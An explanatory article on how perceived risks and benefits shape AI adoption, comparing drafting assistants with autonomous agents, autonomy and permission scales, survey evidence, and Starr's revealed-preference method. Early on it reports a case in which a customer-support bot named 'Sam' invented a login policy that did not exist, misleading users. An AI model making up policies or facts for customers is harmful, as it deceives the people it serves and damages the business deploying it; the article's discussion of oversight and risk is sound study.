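# How perceived risks and benefits shape the adoption of AI, and whether deployment choices can make AI safer

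## What does it mean to steer society toward safer kinds of AI?

Steering society toward safer kinds of AI means encouraging people and organisations to use AI systems that are less likely to do harm. Governments, developers and large buyers can try to do this through rules, prices, product settings or public information. It only makes sense where AI can do a job in more than one way, which is often the case. For example, a company that answers customers' emails can buy a chatbot that drafts replies for its staff to send. Or it can buy an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other software, and let it send the replies itself.

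Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, sells both an AI assistant for employees and AI agents. *Using auto assist to solve tickets* describes the assistant, which suggests a reply that an employee can approve, edit or dismiss. The agents hold whole conversations with customers and act in a company's other systems with limited supervision. Zendesk charges for the agents by the number of requests they resolve without passing them to a person.

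An employee who reviews a chatbot's drafts is there to catch errors like one made in April 2025 at Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor. Some Cursor users were logged out when they switched devices, and when they wrote to customer support, a bot named "Sam" blamed a new login policy that didn't exist. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the story spread among software developers and that users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. An employee reading a draft of that email might have stopped it. But with forty more drafts waiting, she might also have approved it without much thought, so we can't assume that the drafting chatbot is safe.

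### The basic terms

A manager who chooses between the two products weighs a *perceived benefit*, the gain she expects, against a *perceived risk*, the harm she expects. Either expectation can be wrong. For example, a manager who has never heard of a support bot inventing a policy may think the chance of this is near zero.

Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants or would accept. She might tell a survey interviewer that she would never let software write to customers unsupervised. Her *revealed preference* is what her choice implies about her values, given the options she had. If she then buys the agent because it saves staff time, the purchase implies that the saving matters more to her than the harm she expects. The economist Paul Samuelson pioneered the theory of revealed preference in 1938 as a way to learn about consumers from their purchases. But market prices do not show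 the full value of goods such as health, as Fujiwara and Campbell point out in a discussion paper on how governments value things that nobody trades. Officials therefore also ask people directly, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* explains how to do so for costs and benefits that have no price.

The manager's *choice set* is everything open to her when she chooses, including using nothing. If her employer has already dismissed most of the support staff, a product that needs an employee to approve each reply is hardly in the set, and we can infer little from her buying the agent about what she thinks of drafts. Sellers also change choice sets. Zendesk has a simpler line of agents that answer questions from a company's own reference material, but since May 2026 only existing users have had access to it, and Zendesk plans to withdraw it at the end of the year. A new buyer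 who wants only that function has to buy the more capable product and leave the rest unused.

One option in a choice set is often the *default*, which applies when a person makes no choice. For example, the coding agent Claude Code requires users to approve each action unless they change the setting, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

*External harm* is harm that a person's use of a product causes to others. The Cursor users who received a false explanation had not chosen the support bot, but it harmed them. Anysphere was harmed too, because it lost subscriptions. Such losses give a company some reason to be careful, though perhaps not enough. Public officials are supposed to count the harm to everyone. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, defines social value to include every benefit, cost and risk that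 affects the well-being of the country's residents.

The *deployment mix* is how total AI use is divided among different kinds of system. Suppose AI is used for a million customer emails in a month. Staff send 700,000 of them after reading a draft, and agents send the other 300,000, so the mix for that task is 70% drafting tools and 30% agents. If the total grows to three million a month and the agents' share drops to 20%, the mix has moved toward drafting, but agents now send 600,000 emails that no employee has read, twice as many as before.

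### Three meanings of "safer kind"

People who call one AI system safer than another may be referring to its design, the permissions it has been given, or how careful its developer is.

A system is safer by design when it can do less on its own or works in a narrower field. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) use the label "Property X" for a cluster of characteristics that includes agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and an awareness of how to influence outcomes. They consider this cluster inherently dangerous in highly capable systems. As an illustration, they rated the level of Property X as "none/low" in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, "low/medium" in the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and "high" in Gato, a DeepMind system that handles tasks in many domains. These ratings were their own judgements, and they concede that there is not yet an agreed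 definition of Property X or a way to measure it. They argue that systems with little of it could still deliver most of the hoped-for benefits of advanced AI, with the losses mainly in areas such as military operations, long-term strategic planning and autonomous scientific discovery. Proposals for "tool AI", which answers a question or performs a bounded task while a person decides what to do with the result, take the same approach.

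Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank designs by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model produces output that has no influence on what the program does next, which fits a simple drafting chatbot. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, picks tools, and decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. They argue that risks to people rise as users cede control. They reason through 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety, using earlier research and what companies write about their products, but they did not count the harm that systems at each level had caused.

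The same model can also become safer when someone narrows what it may do, or who may use it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how the oil company ExxonMobil approaches this. Reviewers first rate what an agent is able to do, on a scale of five levels, and then decide separately how much autonomy to allow it, on another scale of five. Human organisations work this way already, since an employee may be perfectly able to do a task and still need a signature first. The authors give the levels of permission nicknames:

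| Level | Nickname | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Do the work themselves and call the agent for single tasks |
| A2 | Instructions on | Ask for advice and carry out every action |
| A3 | Eyes on | Supervise while the agent acts |
| A4 | Mind on | Set goals and limits, and no longer watch each step |
| A5 | Mind off | Write the policies under which the agent makes its own decisions |

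Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at A1 to A3. The drafting chatbot would be at A2. The agent that sends emails would be at A4, assuming that staff set its limits and remain available for difficult cases.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same separation from the user's side. They imagine an agent with a fixed model and set of tools, give it one request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and describe five ways it could work. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. In the most autonomous version, the user can only read a log and press an emergency off switch.

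Design and permission are easy to confuse because both can make a system "less autonomous". One way to tell them apart is to ask whether anyone could undo the restriction by changing a setting. A chatbot with no connection to the mail server cannot send an email whatever its manager decides, but an agent that needs approval to send one can do so freely once an administrator lifts the requirement. Zendesk's drafting assistant already lets administrators pre-approve some actions, such as checking an order's shipping status, to run without an employee, though in most cases a refund still needs one. An approval requirement can also weaken without a change of setting if the person approving requests stops reading them. Feng and colleagues raise this worry about "rubber stamping", and add that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task is about as risky as one that needs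 no approval.

The developer's safety culture can add to the dangers of the system itself, according to Matteucci and colleagues. Staff in a cautious organisation would treat worrying behaviour as a red flag, while staff elsewhere might never report it. Suppose two companies build agents with the same design and the same permissions. One spends months trying to provoke its agent into inventing policies and investigates every complaint, while the other tests for a week. A buyer will struggle to inspect this difference in the developers' habits, even though they can inspect each product's settings.

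One system can be safer than another in one of these senses and more dangerous in another. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Because it can do so little, it is safer by design than an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, even if that second agent is more closely supervised because it stops to ask its user before continuing. Most people would rightly prefer to leave the calculator agent unattended, but judging by supervision alone would favor the other agent.

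The same can happen in the email case. Suppose a start-up that does almost no testing sells a chatbot that can only draft emails, while a company with a long record of careful testing sells an agent that also sends them. The chatbot has the safer design but the less careful developer. Which product misleads fewer customers depends on how often each one makes things up and how many of the chatbot's made-up claims the staff notice.

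Whether an action needs approval is also separate from whether it can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the need for human approval as a matter of how people set up the work, and reversibility as a property of the action. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves its changes to a version-controlled archive, where a programmer can restore the old version, with an agent that issues commands to a chemical plant. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Requiring an employee's approval may stop a bad email from going out, but it doesn't make a sent email reversible.

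Even scales that measure only autonomy can rank the same agent differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists scales based on how well the agent performs, on the agent's role toward the user, and on the user's role toward the agent. An agent that sends emails using a fixed menu of functions, with no way for the company's staff to step in, would be at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. Mitchell and colleagues would not call it fully autonomous, because they keep that term for systems that write and run their own code. Any claim that use is moving toward "less autonomous" AI therefore depends on the scale chosen.

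### The four claims that have to hold

The argument that society can make AI safer by changing which AI people choose runs through four claims:

1. Perceived risks and benefits affect which AI systems people adopt, and whether they adopt any.
2. Governments, developers or buyers can steer that adoption, through information, options, defaults, prices or rules.
3. When adoption shifts, developers change what they build.
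4. The change lowers the total risk from AI, external harm included.

If each of the four claims had a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only 24%. More modest versions of the argument depend on fewer claims. For example, a ban on unsupervised agents could work even on buyers who see no risk in them. A company that withdraws its agent's permission to send emails may keep some customers from getting a false answer, even if no developer hears about the change.

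A survey can show whether people who find AI riskier use it less, but that correlation wouldn't establish that perceptions affect adoption, because daily use may itself calm a person's fears. Following the same people over time would give stronger evidence. An experiment would be stronger still if it gave a random half of the participants an account of something like the Cursor case and then recorded what all of them went on to use. It would record actual use because people may not use what they say they would.

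To find out whether adoption can be steered, researchers need to change one feature of the choice and keep the rest the same. A vendor could make its tool draft by default for half of its new customers and send by default for the other half, then compare the two groups a year later. Records of ordinary use are easier to get but harder to interpret. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models and tracked how often Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each action. All of those users started from the same cautious default, so researchers cannot tell from the records what a different default would have done. The records also cover only one company's models, and Anthropic cannot see checks that a customer's staff make later in their own systems.

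To learn how developers respond when demand shifts, researchers have to look at which products developers release and retire, what they charge, and where they spend their research money. Nobody can observe what the industry would have built if demand had not shifted, but economists can model it. Historians can study other technologies where demand or regulation changed in one country but not in its neighbour, and see whether manufacturers responded.

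Total risk is the hardest to test. Records of failures help, and the AI Incident Database lists the Cursor case as *Incident 1039*. But researchers can't calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents without also knowing how many emails the bots sent. This incident became known because annoyed programmers posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, and less noticeable errors may never be recorded. Researchers would also have to track both the amount of AI use and the mix of AI types. Matteucci and colleagues compare the problem to power generation, where the danger to the climate comes from a large total capacity combined with enough high-carbon plants, so a grid can emit less per unit of electricity and still emit more each year. For harms that have not yet happened, such as people losing control of a very capable system, there are no incidents to count, so the evidence has to come from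 laboratory tests, models and expert judgement.

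## How do perceived risks and benefits affect whether people use AI?

Surveys consistently find that people who expect more benefit from AI think better of it and are more willing to use it. In most samples, people who see more risk are less willing to use AI, but in a large Chinese survey they were slightly more willing. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires about attitudes and intentions, so it is hard to tell whether perceptions lead people to use AI or using AI changes their perceptions.

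### How the models explain adoption

In the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, a person's intention to use a technology depends on how useful she thinks it would be to her and how easy she thinks it would be to use. Intention then leads to use. For example, an employee who answers customers' emails may expect a drafting assistant to save her two minutes per reply, and see that it takes one click. She then plans to use it and, if nothing prevents her, does so. Ease of use also adds to usefulness, because time spent operating the assistant reduces the time it saves.

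In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues proposed a broader model, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology. It keeps close equivalents of Davis's two beliefs and adds social influence, such as whether colleagues expect a person to use the tool, and practical conditions, such as whether help is available when it breaks.

Neither model has an obvious place for the fear that a tool will do harm. As *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a study of Chinese adults' attitudes to AI, points out, researchers developed these models for conventional software, without uncertainty, opacity and potential harm in mind. Researchers who study AI have therefore added perceived risk as a further belief. In its simplest form, the extended model is:

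willingness to use = (*a* × perceived benefit) − (*b* × perceived risk)

Researchers estimate the weights *a* and *b* from survey answers. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, one extra point of perceived benefit offsets two points of perceived risk. The formula assumes that people judge benefit and risk separately and then subtract the risk from the benefit.

The affect heuristic casts doubt on that assumption. It is a mental shortcut in which people judge the risks and benefits of something by how much they like or dislike it. On this account, a person who likes AI judges its risk to be low and its benefit to be high, and a person who dislikes it does the reverse. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic studied this inverse relationship, in which people tend to rate technologies they consider useful as safer. The pattern is odd because there is no general reason why useful things should be safe.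 Patients accept the dangers of chemotherapy, for example, because it can save their lives.

The two accounts make different predictions about advertising. Suppose an advert describes only how much time an AI agent saves. According to the formula, the advert raises perceived benefit and doesn't change perceived risk, but according to the affect heuristic, it also lowers perceived risk, even though the agent is no safer. If the affect heuristic is right, buyers may not seek out safer AI, because a likeable product could seem safe whatever its design.

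### How much weight people give to risk

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University, is the broadest attempt to measure these weights for AI. They surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, a sample that resembled the population in age, gender and education. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". They rated how likely each was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with zero as neutral.

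On average, participants rated the risk at 35, the benefit at −5 and the overall value at −20. They gave the lowest overall ratings to criminals misusing AI (−66), AI deciding about people's deaths (−51) and AI supervising private life (−51). They gave the highest to AI improving health (+24), keeping elderly people company in care (+18) and helping with the participant's own tasks (+18). Low risk was not enough to make an application attractive. For example, participants rated AI that creates valuable works of art as one of the least risky items, but also one of the least useful.

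The averages depend heavily on which statements the researchers chose. Some, such as "AI misused by criminals", describe something no one would choose to adopt, and a list with more household products would probably have scored better. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the relationship between the ratings is more dependable than the averages because it was similar whether they compared people or statements.

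Perceived benefit had more weight than perceived risk when both were used to predict overall value. Across the 71 statements, 10 more points of perceived benefit went with nearly 7 more points of overall value, while 10 more points of perceived risk went with about 5 fewer. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, quotes Brauner's conclusion that developers and policymakers who want more acceptance may do better to highlight tangible benefits than to mitigate risks. Brauner calls this finding controversial, given dangers such as data breaches.

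The advice doesn't follow from the weights alone. A weight measures how far the overall rating moves when a perception moves by one point, not how much that perception contributed to the negative average. Multiplying the average risk rating of 35 by its weight of 0.49 shows that risk lowered the overall rating by about 17 points. The same calculation for benefit gives a loss of only 3 or 4 points, so perceived risk accounts for most of the distance between neutral and the average overall rating of −20. Whether a developer gains more acceptance by publicising benefits or by reducing risks depends on how far each perception can move, which the survey didn't test.

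It is also unclear whether participants weighed risks against benefits. Risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the variation in overall value between statements, which is a very close fit for survey data. Statements with higher risk ratings also had lower benefit ratings, as the affect heuristic would predict. The results would look much the same if participants had a single feeling about each statement and used it to rate how risky, useful and positive the statement was. But the inverse relationship between risk and benefit could also be partly accurate, because AI that determines warfare may be both more dangerous and less useful to an ordinary German than AI that carries out medical diagnoses.

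The researchers also asked how harmful each development would be to society, but they dropped the question from the analysis because the answers followed those about personal risk so closely (a correlation of 0.93). We therefore can't tell from the weights whether people care less about harm to others than about harm to themselves.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared how the German public and 119 academic AI experts rated the same statements. The experts saw less risk (19, against 35 for the public) and more benefit (+15 against −5), and their overall judgment was close to neutral (−4 against −20). They weighted benefit about three times as heavily as risk, while the public weighted it about twice as heavily.

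| Ratings compared | Weight of perceived risk | Weight of perceived benefit | Variation in overall value explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 statements, averaged over the public | −0.49 | 0.67 | 97% |
| 1,100 members of the public | −0.36 | 0.70 | 82% |
| 119 AI experts | −0.20 | 0.62 | 55% |

Experts rated AI more favourably than the public because they expected less harm and more benefit. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' equation gives a predicted overall value of about −20, almost exactly what the public gave. Experts gave less weight to risk, but this makes little difference because their equation starts from a lower base. An expert who was neutral about both risk and benefit would still rate AI at −10.

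The experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups of people, while the public thought it more likely that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control. Some of the overall gap may come from differences other than expertise. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own networks and by emailing researchers, and these experts were much younger than the public sample and mostly male. Within the German public, older people saw more risk and less benefit.

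### When risk doesn't put people off

*Beyond Risk Reduction* uses 10,294 valid responses from face-to-face interviews conducted across 31 Chinese provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. Participants rated how acceptable they found eleven AI applications, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Household robots scored highest, at 5.66, and virtual companions lowest, at 3.96. Participants also rated the benefits they expected from AI, such as convenience and lower costs, and the risks, such as lost jobs and invaded privacy.

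The researchers focused mainly on trust, which many earlier studies had treated as reducing perceived risk. They separated four aspects of trust in automated technology: a general readiness to trust it, and the beliefs that it is competent, means well, and keeps to principles such as honesty. All four were associated with higher perceived benefit, but only the belief that the technology means well was associated with lower perceived risk. People with a greater general readiness to trust saw slightly more risk, and the other two beliefs had no clear connection with perceived risk in the main analysis. It makes sense that trusting AI's competence need not reduce perceived risk, since a translator who thinks AI translates very well has more reason to worry about her job than one who thinks it translates badly.

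Perceived benefit was again the strongest predictor of acceptance, with a weight of 0.30 after the researchers controlled for trust and how well people said they understood AI. Perceived risk had a weight of +0.06, so people who saw more risk were slightly more accepting. This held for the products that most people had heard of, but perceived risk had no significant connection with acceptance of the least known products.

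The researchers suggest three reasons. People who follow AI closely may notice more of both its risks and its benefits. Large expected benefits may outweigh the risks. Or people in a country that is adopting AI quickly with official encouragement may regard risk as a normal part of progress. The first reason fits their finding that participants who rated their own understanding of AI more highly reported more benefit, more risk and more acceptance.

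Another possible explanation is that some participants tend to agree with any statement they hear. The benefit and risk questions asked participants to agree or disagree with statements, so these people would score high on both, and they might also call more products acceptable. The researchers ran a statistical check for such distortions and considered a serious one unlikely, but the check is fairly crude. They also excluded from the main analysis more than a third of the participants, who had answered "do not know" to important questions. If some of those people avoid AI because it frightens them, excluding them would make the analysis understate how much perceived risk deters people.

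This weight is so small that the safest reading is that perceived risk did little to deter acceptance in China, not that worry encourages it. The result also doesn't directly contradict the German one, because finding a household robot acceptable is different from welcoming a future in which AI determines warfare.

Two studies closer to ordinary adoption found, as expected, that people who saw more risk in AI were less willing to use it. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine consulting a chatbot about a health condition. Willingness to use it and to tell it personal information was higher among those who saw more benefit and lower among those who saw more risk. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found the same relationship between perceived risk and willingness to adopt AI among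 139 students, most of them in computer or data science.

Yu and colleagues measured students' perceptions of AI risk in two ways. They asked how much students worried about named dangers, such as bias and privacy loss, and how risky ten products seemed when described without naming any danger. Students specialising in AI-related subjects worried more about the named dangers, but they recognised less risk in the products and were more willing to adopt them. So someone can worry about algorithmic bias and still see nothing wrong with one of the products described, a platform that ranks job applicants. A public campaign that makes people more anxious about AI in general might therefore do little to change which products they choose.

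A single risk rating also does not show what people are afraid of, a criticism that *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) makes of most surveys on the subject. People who call an AI judge risky may be thinking of wrongful convictions, discrimination, or a judge without empathy. A developer could reduce wrongful convictions by making the system more accurate, but that would not reassure someone who wants a human to hear her case.

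### Supporting AI for other people

Welcoming an AI agent in society is different from being willing to use it oneself. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 US adults about agents that respond to people's feelings and social situations. In two scenarios set at home, an agent suggests a break when its user is overwhelmed with work or raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls. In two set in a hospital, an agent gives directions to a confused visitor or tells the care team that a patient is distressed. The agent in each scenario could be a chatbot, an autonomous robot, or a robot that a person operates remotely, which made twelve versions in all.

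For each version, participants rated whether they would seek out the service, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. In all twelve versions, gladness for others was rated higher than willingness to seek the service. The average gap was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four-fifths of a step on the five-point scale participants used.

Some of the gap between people's support for a kind of AI and their interest in using it probably has nothing to do with fear. A person whose parents are young and healthy has no need for a fall alarm, which is why the researchers asked about avoidance separately. People can also be glad, without giving anything up, that others can have something they want. The researchers told participants to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human, so the answers don't reflect doubts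 about whether such agents work. The participants came from an online panel, so the size of the gap may be different for Americans in general. But anyone who predicts use of a kind of AI from public support for it will probably overestimate that use.

Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were more positive on every measure. From the least to the most knowledgeable quarter by self-rating, willingness to seek the services rose from 0.45 to 0.72, and gladness for others rose from 0.69 to 0.89. Even in the most knowledgeable quarter, willingness to seek the services was lower than gladness for others.

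### Why firms may turn AI down

Perceived risks and benefits are harder to link to use in firms, because the person who buys AI is often not the person who uses it. The manager from the email example may buy a drafting assistant that her staff consider useless and never open. Or she may refuse to buy one because she fears for the company's reputation, while her staff use their own chatbots without telling her.

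A firm may go without AI because it considers AI too dangerous or because it has no use for it. The difference matters a great deal for steering. A bakery that sells everything over the counter and receives five emails a week would not buy a safer email agent, because it doesn't need an email agent at all. A law firm that receives hundreds of emails a day but fears that an agent would reveal a client's secrets might well buy a safer one.

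Surveys of the general public can't show how many firms resemble the bakery and how many resemble the law firm, because a citizen's opinion of AI in business is different from a firm's reason for buying it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found only ten on business. The German and Chinese researchers didn't ask managers why their companies had turned AI down.

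A survey that records only a firm's main reason for not using AI can understate how much risk deters firms that could use it. A bakery with no use for AI will give that as its reason, and researchers won't learn whether its owner would also have worried about risk. Suppose that 80 of 100 non-using firms have no use for AI and 15 of the other 20 avoid it because of risk. Only 15% of all non-users would cite risk, but 75% of those with a use for AI would. The 75% figure is more relevant to a developer deciding whether a safer product would find new buyers.

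### Do perceptions cause use?

A correlation between low perceived risk and AI use doesn't show which came first, because using AI may itself reduce people's fears. Comparing users with non-users is even more misleading if some people quit after a bad experience, since the users who remain are the more satisfied ones.

A third factor can also produce the correlation. In the German study, people who felt more prepared to deal with AI saw more benefit in it and less risk. They may also use it more because they find it easier to use, as the technology acceptance model would predict. Perceived risk and use would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

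In a survey of 3,915 Dutch adults, *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) found that people who more often asked chatbots about their health saw automated decisions in healthcare as less risky. People who were more familiar with AI concepts such as deepfakes and algorithms saw those decisions as both more helpful and more risky. Both associations were small, and few participants had used a chatbot for health questions at all. Using a chatbot may reassure people, while learning about AI may alert them to its dangers. But people who are less worried may also be more likely to try chatbots. These explanations are hard to separate with data from only the first of six planned rounds of a panel study. Later rounds could show whether perceived risk tends to fall before or after people start using chatbots.

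Beets and colleagues randomly assigned participants to imagine either physical conditions, such as anaemia, or psychological ones, such as an eating disorder. Each participant considered a more and a less sensitive condition, and people were more inclined to use the chatbot for the less sensitive one. This design gives some evidence of how the topic affects people's intention to use a chatbot. Worried people were also less inclined to use one, but this finding is a correlation because the researchers did not randomly assign how worried participants were. The experiment measured intentions about an imagined situation and did not record whether anyone later used a chatbot.

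These limits are common in the field. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys, and about 12% were experiments within surveys, so much of the research relies on what people say. These studies may still provide causal evidence, because surveys can follow people over time and experiments within them can change what participants believe.

If the affect heuristic is right, people randomly shown a warning about AI in an experiment would see AI as less useful as well as more dangerous, and either perception could cause a later fall in use. That would be a serious flaw for a psychologist testing the formula. A government deciding whether to publish the warning would mind less, because it mainly needs to know whether use changed.

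It would also need to know what people switched to, since a frightened customer might replace an agent with a drafting tool or stop using AI altogether. Brauner and colleagues and the Chinese researchers both asked people to rate uses of AI one at a time, so neither survey shows how people choose between a safer and a riskier way of doing the same job. Mathur and colleagues came closer to testing this by varying the type of agent, and their results suggest that a general wish for human control doesn't predict such choices well. In the German survey, 45% of participants named human control and supervision as the most important aim of AI governance. Yet of the twelve versions that the Americans rated, they were least willing to seek out a robot, remotely controlled by a person, that would notice when they were overwhelmed with work and suggest a break.

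## Does using AI show that people accept its risks?

Using AI shows that a person expects to gain from it, given her other options, but not that she accepts all of its risks. She may not know about some of them, she may have no good alternative, and some of the harm may fall on other people. So someone can use AI every day and tell a pollster that its risks outweigh its benefits without contradicting herself.

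### Polls and usage figures

Australians have become more negative about AI, according to *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), a poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In 2026, 34% said AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its potential risks, down from 45% in 2024. The share who said the risks outweigh the benefits rose from 52% to 64%.

AI use grew quickly in the same period. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had fewer than 400 million weekly users in January 2025 and nearly 800 million by August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). By November, the average user was spending 17 minutes a day in the app, about 6% more than in March. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August to about $19 billion in mid-December.

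The ChatGPT figures cover the whole world, and international polls are less negative than the Australian one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In 2025, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. The share who said these products make them nervous also rose, from 50% to 52%. Part of the difference from the Australian result may come from the wording, because Ipsos asked about products and services while the Lowy Institute asked about society. A translator who finds a chatbot useful but expects AI to put her colleagues out of work could agree with the Ipsos statement and still tell the Lowy Institute that the risks are greater.

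Asking the same people about both use and concern is more informative. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults that did this. In the survey, 62% said they interact with AI at least several times a week. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. More people rated AI's risks for society as high (57%) than rated its benefits as high (25%).

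Since 62% of American adults interact with AI several times a week and 57% rate its risks to society as high, at least 19% must do both. If use and worry were unrelated, about 35% would. Willingness to use AI overlaps with worry even more, because 73% would let AI help at least a little with their daily activities, so at least 30% must be both willing and worried.

Young adults also combine heavier use of AI with greater concern about it. Only 26% of adults under 30 interact with AI less than several times a week, compared with 54% of those aged 65 and older. But 61% of the younger group expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about 40% of the older group. Young people's heavier use evidently doesn't come from a belief that AI is good for everyone.

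### The case for trusting use over polls

A sceptic would give little weight to stated opinions about AI, because someone who tells a pollster that AI is too risky doesn't have to give anything up. A subscriber, however, pays every month and can cancel. If she keeps paying, the product is probably worth at least its price to her, whatever she says about AI in general.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that people tend to consider the current risks of most activities unacceptably high. If people say this about most of the things they keep doing, then saying it about AI is weak evidence that they would stop using it.

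According to a 1977 essay on product safety, available from the Cato Institute, people take some avoidable risks because they want the benefits that come with them. They could avoid many injuries by living in a house without stairs or paying someone else to shovel their snow, but many don't. They take on more risk until the benefit of a little more equals the expected cost of the extra accidents. On this view, people who worry about AI have already taken those worries into account when they decide to use it.

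The spending figures show that many people value AI. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT's 35 million consumer subscribers in July 2025 were paying at least $8.4 billion a year, assuming each paid the standard $20 a month. Some employees also seem to use AI at work without being told to. In Epoch AI's poll of American voters, 36% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18% said their employer provided a chatbot. Another 18% weren't sure, so the gap could be smaller, but employees who don't know whether their employer provides a chatbot probably weren't told to use one.

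But those 35 million subscribers were only about one in twenty of ChatGPT's weekly users. The rest paid nothing, so their use shows only that they expected the benefit to outweigh the time it took and any harm they had in mind. That benefit might be large or as small as finding a recipe slightly faster.

The sceptic also goes too far in dismissing polls, because people's answers vary in sensible ways. Kennedy and colleagues found that 74% of Americans want AI to have at least a small role in forecasting the weather and 66% in developing medicines, but 73% want it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God. Respondents who were simply grumbling about technology would not distinguish so clearly between uses. Their answers still don't show how much they would give up to keep AI out of religion, and pollsters seldom ask.

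### Starr's attempt to measure acceptable risk

The Cato Institute's essay treats behaviour as a sign of the risks that individuals accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use behaviour to measure the risks that society as a whole accepts. He assumed that society finds, by trial and error, an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its costs. If so, the death rate of a long-established technology shows how much risk people will accept for a benefit as large as the one it provides.

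Starr used accident records to estimate the death rates of several activities, such as mining, driving and flying. He then estimated each activity's benefit in money, using wages for mining and, for electricity, the income that the country would lose without it. By plotting risk against benefit, he hoped to find a curve that officials could use to decide how safe a new technology should be.

He concluded that the risk people accept is roughly proportional to the cube of the benefit:

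accepted risk = *k* × benefit³

Here *k* is a constant. If one technology is twice as beneficial as another, people will accept eight times (2³) as much risk from it. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with the same benefit, such as eating food that contains preservatives.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, could not reproduce these results from Starr's data. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting curve had an exponent of 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary ones, the exponent was about 6.

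| Exponent | Where it comes from | Change in accepted risk when the benefit doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Starr, all activities | 8 times |
| 1.8 | Otway and Cohen, voluntary activities | 3.5 times |
| 6 | Otway and Cohen, involuntary activities | 64 times |

The two new curves also cross, so no single number such as 1,000 can describe the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen did not claim that their exponents were right. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and he had placed one of them arbitrarily because it represented natural hazards, which have no benefit. With so few points, moving one can change the whole curve.

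The benefits were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference changes the accepted risk by a factor of 1,000. An official using the formula could approve or reject the same power station depending on the accounting method.

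Even the link between pay and danger in mining was doubtful. Miners would earn something even if their work were perfectly safe, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for basic pay. The remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the accident rate, not to its cube root as Starr's formula implies. Smaller coal mines also had more accidents than larger ones but generally paid less, which would not happen if wages simply compensated miners for danger.

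Starr himself had warned about the formulas, and Otway and Cohen objected mainly to people who treated the formulas as laws of behaviour. They also saw an advantage in his method, because it draws on real-world decisions and avoids the artificial conditions of a laboratory.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein also doubted Starr's assumptions, and in 1978 they and their colleagues asked people directly which risks they would accept. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They saw little connection between the risks and the benefits, which would be surprising if society had already found a good balance. But they said they would accept more risk from activities with larger benefits. Starr was therefore probably right that people will accept more risk for a larger benefit, even if current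 death rates do not show how much.

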